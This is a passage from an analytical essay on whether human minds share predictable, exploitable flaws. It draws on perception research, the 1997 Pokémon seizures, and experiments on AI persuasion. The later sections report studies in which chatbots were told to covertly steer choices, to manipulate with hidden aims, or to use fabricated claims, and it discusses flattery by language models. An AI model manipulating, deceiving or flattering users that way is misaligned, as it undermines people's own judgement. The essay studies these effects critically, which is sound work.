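Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that the illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. Some of their best evidence comes from animals. Experimenters trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then showed them two equal lines with fins. The fish chose the line that looks longer to people. They had grown up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls, where they could have seen the inside of a corner but never the outside. Pigeons, parakeets, horses and capuchin monkeys also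 behave as if they see the illusion, though one study found no sign of it in pet dogs.

Other evidence also shows that the illusion does not require carpentry. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves photographed outdoor scenes with few if any human artefacts and measured the distance of every point with a laser scanner. Where the image contained a pattern like the line with outward fins, the object that produced it tended to be longer. The bias was equally strong in scenes with buildings. The illusion also persists when semicircles or dots replace the fins, and it occurs by touch. Blindfolded people who ran a finger over raised lines showed an illusion of 30 per cent, compared with 28 per cent by sight, and people blind from birth feel it about as strongly as others do.

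Nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, had been blind or nearly blind with cataracts since infancy. Surgeons replaced the lens in one of each child's eyes, and 48 hours later the children took off the patch and looked at several versions of the figure. All nine chose the line with outward fins as longer every time. Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure crude and the children's earlier sight uncertain. Amir and Firestone reply that the chance of nine coin tosses all coming up heads is only 1 in 512, and that some of the people who feel the illusion by touch could not detect even light.

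The reply is a good argument against the claim that people need visual experience to have the illusion, but it does not show that everybody has it. If only 72 per cent of such children saw the illusion, all nine children in a sample would still see it about one time in twenty.

Amir and Firestone also reexamined older data. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that the illusion was strongest on average among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the jungle of southern India. The difference between them and his English participants is not statistically reliable, but the illusion was reliably stronger among them than among the pastoralist Toda of the same region, and carpentry does not explain that difference. A 1970 study found that rural Xhosa people in South Africa were more susceptible to the illusion than urban ones.

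The 1960s data also have problems. Segall and his colleagues dropped participants whose answers looked confused, including those who picked the illusory answer every time, and in some samples they dropped more than half. Including everyone would have moved the Zulu score closer to the Western ones. People in most of the supposedly uncarpentered societies lived in rectangular houses. One tester admitted feeling an impulse to correct participants who gave an unexpected answer.

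McCauley and Henrich had anticipated some of this. They argued that if sloppy methods had produced the differences, the African groups, who spoke many languages, should have differed from each other as much as from the Americans. But interpreters and unfamiliar tests could have affected all the African samples and not the American one, which would produce the same kind of gap. Amir and Firestone also find it odd that miners, who spend their days among rails and straight tunnels, were so little affected by the illusion. The version of the theory that McCauley and Henrich defend can explain this, because it holds that entering a mine as an adult comes too late to change how someone sees the illusion.

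### What may still vary

The challenge refutes the claim that culture creates the illusion, but upbringing may still make it stronger or weaker. In the related Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller when large circles surround it. The Himba, a semi-nomadic people in Namibia, experience this illusion, but less strongly than English participants do.

The question is still open, and other researchers have answered Amir and Firestone with new data. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested several illusions on people in the United Kingdom and the United States, in a developing Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences, including in how people mentally complete partly hidden shapes, a process psychologists had assumed was universal. In a later version, *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual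 perception*, they concede that some earlier comparisons of rural and urban people found limited effects or used limited methods.

The clearest result in *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* concerns the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which a viewer can find either rectangles or circles. Among British and American participants, 97 per cent saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, whereas 96 per cent of Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw circles first. Few psychological differences between populations are this large.

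But unlike the Müller-Lyer figure, the Coffer pattern contains both shapes, so neither group is mistaken. The groups may differ in what they attend to, and Amir and Firestone doubt that effects of attention count as changes to vision itself. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* adds that nobody has shown that the shapes of people's buildings cause the difference.

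The distinction between seeing and attending may be decisive for a philosopher of perception, but it hardly matters to a persuader. A poster that relies on viewers noticing the rectangles first would fail in a Himba village in either case.

Comparisons of the United States and China support the same conclusion. Michael Frank of Stanford University and his colleagues repeated 12 tasks on which earlier researchers had reported cultural differences, and most of the differences did not reappear. Scientific American reports that the Ebbinghaus illusion was about equally strong in both countries. But when people described a picture they had just seen, the Americans said more about the red bicycle and the Chinese participants said more about the grass behind it. Frank found that differences tended to appear in tasks that involved language or slow, effortful reasoning. Persuasion nearly always involves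 language and often involves this kind of reasoning.

Individuals also differ in how strongly they experience the Müller-Lyer illusion, and not only because of measurement noise, since people who see a strong illusion also tend to feel a strong one by touch. In the master's thesis *Müller-Lyer Illusion susceptibility is conditionally predicted by autistic trait expression*, Tailor (2022) cites some evidence that autistic people are less prone to visual illusions of size, but warns that different ways of measuring the bias can give different results.

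### From seeing to believing

If Amir and Firestone are right that nearly everybody has the Müller-Lyer illusion from birth, it would be a good match for identical code, since no amount of knowledge removes it. Yet it gives an attacker very little. Kahneman pointed out that someone who has measured the lines believes they are equal even though one still looks longer. Fodor likewise held that a perceptual unit delivers an appearance, and the person then decides what to believe in light of everything else she knows. That decision depends on the contents of her mind, where people differ most.

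This protection is limited because most people have never measured the lines in front of them, and Kahneman added that a person resists the illusion only by recognising the pattern and remembering what she knows about it. Otherwise she will believe what she sees. Framing and repetition are harder to spot than the fins on a line, and they affect the judgement itself.

How many people a persuader could reach with such tendencies also depends on whether the same people are susceptible to each of them. Suppose each of five techniques works on 40 per cent of the population. If susceptibility to each technique is independent of susceptibility to the others, at least one will work on 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent of people. If the same 40 per cent fall for all five, the other 60 per cent are safe from all of them. Even in the first case, no single technique works on most people, so the persuader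 would have to discover five flaws instead of one and try each of them on nearly everybody.

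## What would count as an exploit of a mind

The third premise holds that a persuader can use predictable flaws in people's judgement to get them to believe or do things they would otherwise refuse. Framing and repetition effects show that such flaws exist, but not that a persuader can use them this way. Testing the premise requires a way to tell an exploit from ordinary persuasion.

### A strict definition

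In the strict sense, an exploit of a mind is an input that reliably produces a response the person would reject on reflection, and does so by bypassing their reasons. This excludes a sales pitch that works once, on one tired customer, because it isn't reliable. A friend's nagging that gets a man to see a doctor probably isn't an exploit either, since he is likely to be glad of it later. Nor is an argument that someone follows and accepts, because it works through their reasons.

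A researcher who measures only how far people move cannot tell an exploit from a good reason, because good evidence also moves most people. Suppose engineers show the residents of a valley that the dam above them is cracking, and 98 per cent leave by nightfall. Hardly any advert has had such a large or uniform effect, but nobody has exploited the residents, because they understood the evidence and would make the same choice again.

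Lies are harder to classify. If the dam is sound and the supposed engineers want to loot the houses, the residents would certainly reject their own decision on learning the truth, but they reasoned properly from false information. So did the Arup employee who wired the money after a call with faked colleagues. Under the strict definition, both are victims of deception, not of a flaw in their reasoning. The distinction matters for the monoculture argument, though it may seem pedantic given how much money Arup lost. A lie has to fit what its audience already believes, so it must change from one audience to the next, whereas a flaw in reasoning could be the same in everyone.

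"On reflection" should mean that the person knows how the influence worked and judges it by the standards she held beforehand, since a cult that has had a recruit for a year will have changed his standards as well as his beliefs. Even this is not quite right, because school changes a child's standards too, and few people would let a ten-year-old decide whether his education was manipulation. The definition gives clear answers only when an influence does not change the person's standards.

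### What software has and minds lack

Ginis and Klein also name two limits of their comparison between the brain and software. The first is that human cognition has no intended function, whereas the CrowdStrike sensor counts as faulty because it didn't do what it was meant to do. The second, which follows from the first, is that it is much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins.

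The reflection test replaces the designer's intention with the person's own considered judgement. This is workable, but it means the same message can count as an exploit of one person and not of another. For example, two people may give to a charity after the same heart-rending story, and a week later one may be glad of it while the other feels used.

Their second limit concerns detection. Software owners pay for protection because they can see the harm from attacks. Ginis and Klein argue that when a belief shifts, people usually construct a justification afterwards, if they notice the change at all. If so, few victims will ever apply the reflection test, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting minds. Nor is it evidence of hidden manipulation. Comparing people who received a message with a control group can reveal an effect that none of them noticed.

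K. Melton, who writes from within the security industry, carries the software comparison much further. In *Intro to Reality Pentesting* she proposes testing human perception the way security firms test networks, by simulating attacks to find weaknesses first. Her model has five layers:

1. The sensory interface takes in sights and sounds. It also gives out a person's voice, face and habits, which an attacker can copy.
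2. The "NeuroCompiler" interprets the input quickly and automatically, before the person is aware of it.
3. The "Mind Kernel" stores beliefs, memories and identity.
4. The "Mesh" is the set of assumptions that a connected group develops and that no member controls.
5. The "Cultural Substrate" consists of the myths and assumptions of a whole civilisation.

Melton thinks most attacks succeed at the second layer, whose errors she calls "consistent across populations", but she gives no figures. *Many Labs 2* found consistency between groups, not individuals. Her best example comes from stage magic, where performers can predict almost perfectly where a small nudge will direct people's attention. Nearly everyone may well share this flaw, but the audience has agreed to sit still and face the stage, and directing people's attention is very different from changing their beliefs.

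People differ most in the upper three layers. In one of her own thought experiments, an attacker changes an organisation's culture over 18 months by shaping what its five most trusted employees read. The attacker has to know a great deal about those five people but does not need a flaw that everyone shares.

Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, called Melton's model "compelling" and said he had never heard cognition described this way. One of his readers pointed out that Melton is not a neurologist, but this is a fairly weak objection because her layers describe what the mind does, not which parts of the brain do it. Another made the more serious objection that the comparison between brains and computers "is doing a lot of unpaid labor". In an operating system, the kernel is a distinct piece of code with special privileges, so "kernel-level access" has an exact meaning.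 If beliefs and identity have no such boundary, the phrase means only that some influences go deep.

Melton concedes that although security researchers score the severity of software flaws on a common scale, nobody has such a scale for a person's susceptibility to a bias. Without one, nobody can check how consistent the second layer's errors are. She also concedes that people have no log they could check to tell whether a belief formed on its own or came from an attacker.

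She takes her definition of a cognitive attack from Canham and Sawyer, who require that it exploit the limits of the mind "without the explicit and informed consent of the target". What people consent to is usually what they would endorse on reflection. A magician's audience, for example, pays to be fooled and does not regret it. But a gambler may knowingly walk into a casino and be appalled the next day at what he did there.

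### Strength and uniformity

A genuine exploit may be weak, or work on only a few people. To separate strength from reach, let a person's response to a message be her rating of something after the message minus the rating she would have given without it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let m be the average response and s the standard deviation. Among machines with the flaw, a software exploit has a very large m and an s near zero, because the attack either succeeds or fails on each machine, and it succeeds on nearly all of them.

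The table assumes that responses follow a bell curve.

| Message | m | s | Moved backwards | Moved forward by more than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform but weak | 5 | 1 | almost nobody | almost nobody |
| Uneven | 5 | 15 | 37% | 16% |
| Uniform and strong | 60 | 10 | almost nobody | almost everybody |

With m = 5 and s = 1, about 95 per cent of people move between 3 and 7 points, so the message works on everyone but only slightly. With m = 5 and s = 15, about a sixth of people move more than 20 points towards the persuader and another sixth move more than 10 points away. An experiment that reports only the average would give the same result for both messages. The monoculture conclusion needs something like the last row, where m is large and s is small relative to m.

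Nobody can observe a single person's response to a message, because she can't both see it and not see it. Comparing her ratings before and after doesn't solve the problem, since she might have changed her mind or ticked a slightly different number anyway. Researchers can only compare groups, which gives them m directly but only indirect evidence about s.

If ratings vary more among people who saw the message than in the control group, that suggests people responded to it differently. Suppose the control group's ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and people's responses are unrelated to where they started. If s, the standard deviation of those responses, is 15, the ratings of the group that saw the message will have a standard deviation of √(25² + 15²), or about 29. If s is 1, it will stay at about 25. But an equal spread does not show that people responded alike. If people who started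 low tended to move up somewhat more than people who started high (a correlation of −0.3), the standard deviation would stay at 25 even with an s of 15. Researchers can also compare average effects between groups, such as young and old or left and right, but this reveals only differences between the groups they thought to compare.

### The 1997 Pokémon broadcast

An input can bypass reasoning entirely and still leave most people unharmed. On 16 December 1997, a scene of flashing light in an episode of the animated series Pokémon caused seizures among viewers across Japan. About 4.6 million households were watching, according to Sheets in *How Pokémon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997*. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency counted 685 people taken to hospital by ambulance, according to the encyclopaedia article *Dennō Senshi Porygon*. Many recovered on the way,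 and hospitals admitted 208. Some medical papers, including *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy*, describe all 685 as children who had seizures, but the agency's count included adults as old as 58.

For the people who had seizures, the scene fits the strict definition well, because their response involved no reasoning and nobody would endorse the result. But 685 people is about one for every 6,700 households watching, and the rate per viewer was lower because many households had more than one child watching. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* cites an estimate that one person in 4,000 has the condition, in which flashing lights or patterns can set off seizures. A larger share, between 0.3 and 8 per cent, show an abnormal brain response to flashing light, though not all of them have epilepsy. Across the whole audience m was close to zero, and a bell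 curve would describe the responses very badly, because almost everybody had no response and a few had an extreme one.

Other counts are higher. *Patient background of the Pokemon phenomenon* (1998) describes a survey at Japanese clinics in which 30 of the 603 children who had watched (5 per cent) reported at least one symptom. But the children were volunteers, and they and their parents filled in the questionnaires weeks after the news broke. GGRecon's *Experts explain the infamous Pokemon episode that hospitalised thousands* cites a study in which the number of children reported as affected rose by 12,000 after frightening accounts spread through the media and schools. Apart from the verified seizures, many of the symptoms had no identifiable physical cause. If that is right, talk about the broadcast accounted for far more reports than the flashing did. Even so, 12,000 is only about one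 child for every 380 households.

Most of the victims could not have known that they were at risk. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76 per cent of the people who had seizures had never had one before. Testing the episode beforehand would probably not have helped either. At a rate of one in 6,700, there is about an 86 per cent chance that none of 1,000 test viewers would have gone to hospital. Experiments usually have a few hundred or a few thousand participants, so a rare but severe vulnerability is easy to miss.

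Broadcasters in Japan and elsewhere then adopted limits on flashing images, and *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that seizures attributed to Japanese television became less common. The rules changed what viewers saw without making them less susceptible, and they don't cover other sources of flashing. Two children in the same paper had seizures from flashing pens. Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri (2026), in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society*, add that short videos and virtual reality headsets produce stimuli that the writers of broadcasting codes did not foresee. Such rules are possible because anybody can measure how fast a screen flashes. A similar rule for sentences would be much harder to write.

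### Steering small choices

The broadcast caused seizures rather than changing what people believed or decided. Two experiments came closer to the monoculture argument by using machines to search for inputs that would bias people's choices.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether adversarial examples, which fool neural networks, also sway people. They showed people two altered versions of one photograph, for as long as they liked, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In some trials the photograph was of something else, such as an omelette. One version had been changed to push neural networks towards "cat" and the other to push them towards another object. People chose the "cat" version slightly more often than chance. With the smallest changes, at most 2 steps on a brightness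 scale of 256, people chose the version altered towards the named object on 52 per cent of trials. A neural network not used to make the changes chose it on 85.3 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the effect was 2 points on people and about 35 on the network.

People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues simply asked them what a picture showed, and nobody mistook an omelette for a cat. The effect appears only when the original picture doesn't help answer the question. It therefore meets the reliability condition as an average over about 390 people and thousands of trials, but hardly for any one person. That average could come from one participant in 25 picking "cat" every time while the others guessed.

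Earlier work had found more variation than a monoculture would suggest. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) reported that people agreed only weakly with machines about adversarial images, and that agreement differed greatly between participants and between images. Agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for superficial cues that let people guess the machine's answer. Veerabadran and colleagues addressed part of this by asking two different questions about the same pair of images, and people's choices changed with the question. They also found that some images swayed separate groups of people, though not equally, which is modest evidence of transfer.

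Their explanation is also relevant to the second premise. Two kinds of neural network with quite different designs both predicted which way people would lean, so Veerabadran and colleagues doubt that the cause is a resemblance between the networks and the brain's wiring. They think people and networks have both become sensitive to the same subtle regularities in natural images. If so, systems can share a weakness because they learned from the same world, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same errors because they faced the same problem.

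In the second experiment, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*) trained a neural network to imitate how people play a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices, and tested the adversary on new people.

In one game, players chose repeatedly between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The game came from an academic competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether mathematical models of choice could influence people better than psychological rules of thumb. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it could decide when to assign them. It tended to assign rewards to the square it didn't want chosen when the player was unlikely to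 pick that square. The 157 players chose the square the adversary wanted 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards.

The imitation had learned from 484 other people, so at least some of what it learned from one group held for another. The strategy also depended on the kind of learner. When Dezfouli and colleagues set the adversary trained on humans against a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent against an adversary built for it. This is probably the best evidence in either experiment that people share a way of learning that an attacker can study in some and use on others.

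But it is doubtful whether the game meets the strict definition. The players sensibly preferred the square that had paid them more often, and the adversary controlled what they saw. That makes the game closer to the deception by the false engineers at the dam than to an exploit of a flaw in reasoning. The stakes were also tiny, at one cent per reward.

Another of their games is a better example of an exploit. Players had to press a key for most symbols and hold back for a few, and the adversary could only change the order of the symbols. The 139 people who played against it made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, about two more than the 9.5 made by people who got a random order. Slips of attention bypass reasons, and the technique was general because the adversary knew nothing about the individual player. The effect was larger in the game with the squares, where the adversary adjusted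 to each player as the game went on. The games are too different to prove that adjusting caused the larger effect, but it is what one would expect if people vary.

Later experiments replaced the games with conversation. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot instructed to favour one of two books got 36 per cent of participants to flip their choice. Despite the title, the steering also worked on participants who correctly guessed which book the chatbot was pushing, and there is only weak evidence that it worked somewhat better on those who did not notice. Someone who recognises the sales pitch and takes the book anyway may simply be happy with the recommendation, in which case the chatbot has not exploited her.

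Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 people who discussed purchases and personal conflicts with an AI agent. Some agents had only a hidden aim to manipulate, and others also had a set of established psychological strategies. The agents without the strategies could be just as effective. Either the model had already learned such strategies from its training text, or the strategies add little to ordinary persuasive talk. The second possibility would count against the idea that a special technique remains to be discovered.

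### Whether fluent AI gets past people's guard

Perhaps the weakness is in how people decide whom to believe, and AI systems benefit from it without using any trick. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) starts from the theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people check what they hear for reasons to doubt it as they take it in. They look for hesitation, self-interest or ignorance, and provisionally accept the claim if they find none. A human who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually had to learn it, but a language model is just as fluent when it is wrong. Maynard calls the model's fluency, helpfulness and lack of an obvious motive "honest non-signals", because they are real but the listener can't infer from them what she could infer from the same qualities in a person.

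He proposes four ways this could make people less wary. Fluent text feels truer, a warm and competent manner invites trust even though the system has nothing at stake, users ask the system to judge claims for them, and training on human approval produces flattery. The first has the best support, since he cites experiments in which easily read claims seemed truer even to people who knew better, and in which warnings did not remove the effect.

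He acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly and that it should generate research rather than settle anything. He cites a very large experiment in which AI messages changed attitudes more than human ones, but a system that offered more or better reasons would produce the same result. A fairer test would compare AI and human texts that are equally fluent, or add hesitation to the AI's answers to see whether people trust them less.

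Even if Maynard is right, lowered vigilance is not an exploit. A patient who accepts a correct answer from a chatbot without checking it would have no reason to reject it on reflection, and Maynard deliberately excludes systems built to manipulate people. His hypothesis is about a missing defence, which would matter if somebody took advantage of it to get people to accept something false.

There is also little reason to think that everyone is equally vulnerable. Maynard expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned, know the subject, face a serious decision, have caught the system in errors, or are comparing sources. These conditions vary from person to person and from day to day. He also thinks vigilance is partly learned, as it was when people became sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century, so people's defences might catch up.

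Flattery fits the monoculture argument worst, because a system that agrees with each user pushes people who disagree in opposite directions. If half of its users favour a policy and half oppose it, and it moves each of them 10 points towards their own side, the mean shift m is 0 and the standard deviation s is 10. An experiment that compared only the averages would find no effect, even though every user had moved.

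## Whether AI persuasion affects different individuals alike

The fourth premise is that a technique that works on some people will also work on most others. This is easiest to test within one country, where people share a language and hear about the same politicians. Researchers cannot observe individual responses directly, so they usually compare groups, such as Democrats and Republicans.

### Opposed groups that move together

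In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) argues from many randomised experiments that opposed groups respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. An argument for immigration, for example, raises support a little among both its opponents and its supporters, so the gap between them stays about the same. A typical article or video advert moves people by about five percentage points, and a third to a half of that effect remains ten days later.

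Coppock thinks it is easy to refute the strong claim that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He separates this from the weaker claim that there is no backlash, meaning that information does not move one group towards its conclusion and another away from it. He found no backlash in any of his experiments, though he thinks it has probably happened somewhere. Widespread backlash would have weakened the monoculture argument, because a technique that repels half its audience can't compromise most of it. But the weaker claim would still be true if one group moved ten times as far as another in the same direction.

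One of Coppock's experiments illustrates the difference. With Emily Ekins and David Kirby, he recruited 860 people from an online labour market to read a Wall Street Journal article in which Senator Rand Paul proposed a flat tax of 14.5 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the article raised support for a flat tax by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Coppock calls this clear evidence of persuasion in parallel, since both groups moved towards the article's position. But Republicans moved about twice as far, and given the standard errors he reports (0.20 and 0.15), a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Ten days later Republicans had kept 80 per cent of their shift and Democrats 58 per cent, so the remaining shift was almost three times as large among Republicans.

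Five political scientists discuss the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). One of them, John Sides, asks whether persuasion still counts as parallel if one party moves two or three times as much as the other. He acknowledges Coppock's point that equal shifts in underlying opinions can look unequal on a survey scale. That may partly explain the flat tax result, but nobody can tell how much.

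Coppock also set aside group cues, which are messages that tell people which groups support a position. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, support usually rises among Republicans and falls among Democrats. Eunji Kim, another of the critics, said most persuasive messages now contain such cues. The "clown attack" seems to depend on something similar, because it discredits an idea through the people who voice it, and liberals and conservatives look down on different people. Even if plain information transfers well from one group to another, such techniques should not.

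A message can move both parties equally on average while affecting individuals very differently, and the averages don't show how many readers moved. Larger tests have the same limitation. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. They concluded that the effects were small regardless of who sent or received the advert, but they could compare only groups of viewers, such as supporters of each party, not individuals.

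### Persuasion by volume

Newer experiments use conversations instead of fixed articles and adverts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

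The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.60 points, 27 per cent more, and no other strategy did as well. Two strategies from research on political persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which involves asking about people's experiences and listening without judgement. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

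The study also directly tested transfer between people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the researchers' system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.32 points for openly available models with only basic conversational training, and raised the smallest of them from about 6 points to about 9. It added only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained extensively. The predictor was trained on conversations with some people and worked on others, so at least part of what makes a reply persuasive must be common to them. But both groups were British adults from the same recruitment platform, so the test measured transfer only between fairly similar people.

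A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on which issues everyone would argue about, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also included professional canvassers, whose median career total was about 10,000 conversations. Compared with a control conversation on a neutral topic, the debaters moved people 8.3 points, the canvassers 6.9 and the AI systems about 13.

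Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they managed 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write replies of about the debaters' length at about their speed. Normally it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters averaged 54 words and about a minute and a half per reply. With the restriction, the AI did as well as the debaters, give or take about 1.7 points. The researchers did not test the restricted AI against the canvassers. They changed length and speed together, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. But the restriction cut the number of checkable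 claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across the human and AI conditions the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

This is evidence against the idea that AI systems have already found a special technique for persuading people. An AI with such a technique should have kept some of its lead over the debaters at 55 words a message, unless the technique needs length or speed.

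### Whether supplying information is an exploit

An exploit, in the strict sense, bypasses a person's reasons and produces a response she would reject on reflection. Supplying information would normally be the opposite. Whether it is depends on why more claims persuade people better, and Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations that their data can't separate:

1. Each claim adds a little weight to the case.
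2. A longer list of claims is more likely to include the one that a particular listener finds convincing.
3. People take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

In the first two cases the listener is weighing reasons, and if the claims are true she has no cause for complaint. The third is closer to an exploit, because it would work even if the arguments were worthless. In the discussion of Coppock's book, Diana Mutz recalled old studies in which longer messages persuaded people better than shorter ones that made exactly the same points. But length probably doesn't fully explain AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

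The listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. People who changed their minds because of false claims were deceived, like the residents in the dam example, but they did not necessarily reason badly.

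The AI's persuasiveness does not seem to come from false claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model without that instruction. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

A better candidate for a shared vulnerability is that nobody can check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation. This limit has little to do with politics or temperament, so an AI system can reach it with almost everyone. If people accepted claims only because they had no time to examine them, their new opinions would probably fade unusually fast, since psychologists find that attitudes formed with less thought tend not to last. The evidence on this is mixed. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had mostly gone, falling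 from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it had not faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, which had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

An experimenter could test this explanation by telling people afterwards which claims were false and giving them time to reconsider. If they returned most of the way to their original opinions only when the case had depended on false claims, they had been reasoning from bad information. If they did so even when every claim was true, the speed and volume had probably overwhelmed their judgement.

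### Who moves more

A person's starting opinion is the trait that most clearly changes the size of the effect. In the 2025 experiments, the average conversation moved people 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points if they had disagreed at first. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had disagreed. Part of the difference arises because someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can move up by only 10 points.

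Opponents were not immune to AI persuasion, but their responses varied widely. In the study with expert persuaders, 48 per cent of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. Just over half of the opponents did not switch sides, although some of them had no doubt moved partway. The AI converted at most 48 per cent, because some people change their answers between surveys anyway.

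Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 traits of the people being persuaded affected the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only initial opinion and prior knowledge of the issue made a statistically reliable difference. The other 12 traits could still have affected how far people moved. For example, if the AI moved young people 18 points and old people 10, while human persuaders moved them 12 and 4, the AI's lead would be 6 points in both groups, even though young people were much easier to persuade.

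*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, a preregistered experiment in which US voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. People moved an average of 3.5 points towards the model's position. The effect came from conversations in which the researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side, which shifted opinions by more than 10 points compared with conversations without instructions. News consumption, interest in politics and familiarity with language models made no detectable difference, although research on news media and campaigns had suggested that only poorly informed voters are easy to move.

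One trait, party affiliation, did matter. People moved less when the model argued against their own party, which Aldahoul and colleagues had not expected. This may not contradict the British finding that people who oppose a policy move more, because a person can oppose a policy without seeing it as a matter of party loyalty, and many of the 707 British issues were probably of that kind. When a model's position does signal a party, it may work partly as a group cue, the kind of message Coppock left out.

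### Opinions and actions

Who a conversation affects can also depend on what the persuader wants from them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. In the first experiment, they were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

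A yes-or-no outcome shows differences between people that a rating scale hides, because each person either signs a petition or doesn't. In the second experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, a large effect by the standards of this research. If the conversation put nobody off, about one person in five signed because of it, and the other four would have signed or refused anyway.

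In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra petition signatures came mainly from people who already did. This pattern needs a new test. If it holds up, the petition effect came mostly from getting sympathetic people to do something they had not got round to doing. That is useful to a campaigner, but compromising people in the security sense means getting them to do things they would otherwise refuse.

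The best technique also depended on the goal. Concentrating on information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, how far a combination moved opinions had practically no correlation with how many signatures it produced. So evidence that a technique changes opinions across different people can't establish that it would change even the same people's actions.

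### No moderator found

It is tempting to conclude from the failed searches for moderators that people respond much alike. The conclusion does not follow, for two reasons.

The first is that moderators are much harder to detect than average effects. Suppose a trial has 2,000 participants, half of whom talk to a persuasive AI, and opinion change has a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. The trial can measure the average effect to within about 1.8 points. If the researchers compare the effect on two halves of the sample, such as people with high and low interest in politics, the margin doubles to about 3.5 points, because each half contains only 1,000 people and the comparison combines the uncertainty of two estimates. If the AI moved one half 10 points and the other half 7, the trial would usually fail to detect the difference.

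The second reason is more serious, because a larger trial would not help. Researchers can identify a trait as a moderator only if they measured it, and whatever makes a person respond to a particular argument may have nothing to do with age, education or party. Suppose an argument moves people 20 points if they have never heard it before and not at all if they have, and that half of the people in every social group have heard it. The average effect is then 10 points in every group, so the researchers find no moderator, even though individual responses have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of the population is immune to the argument.

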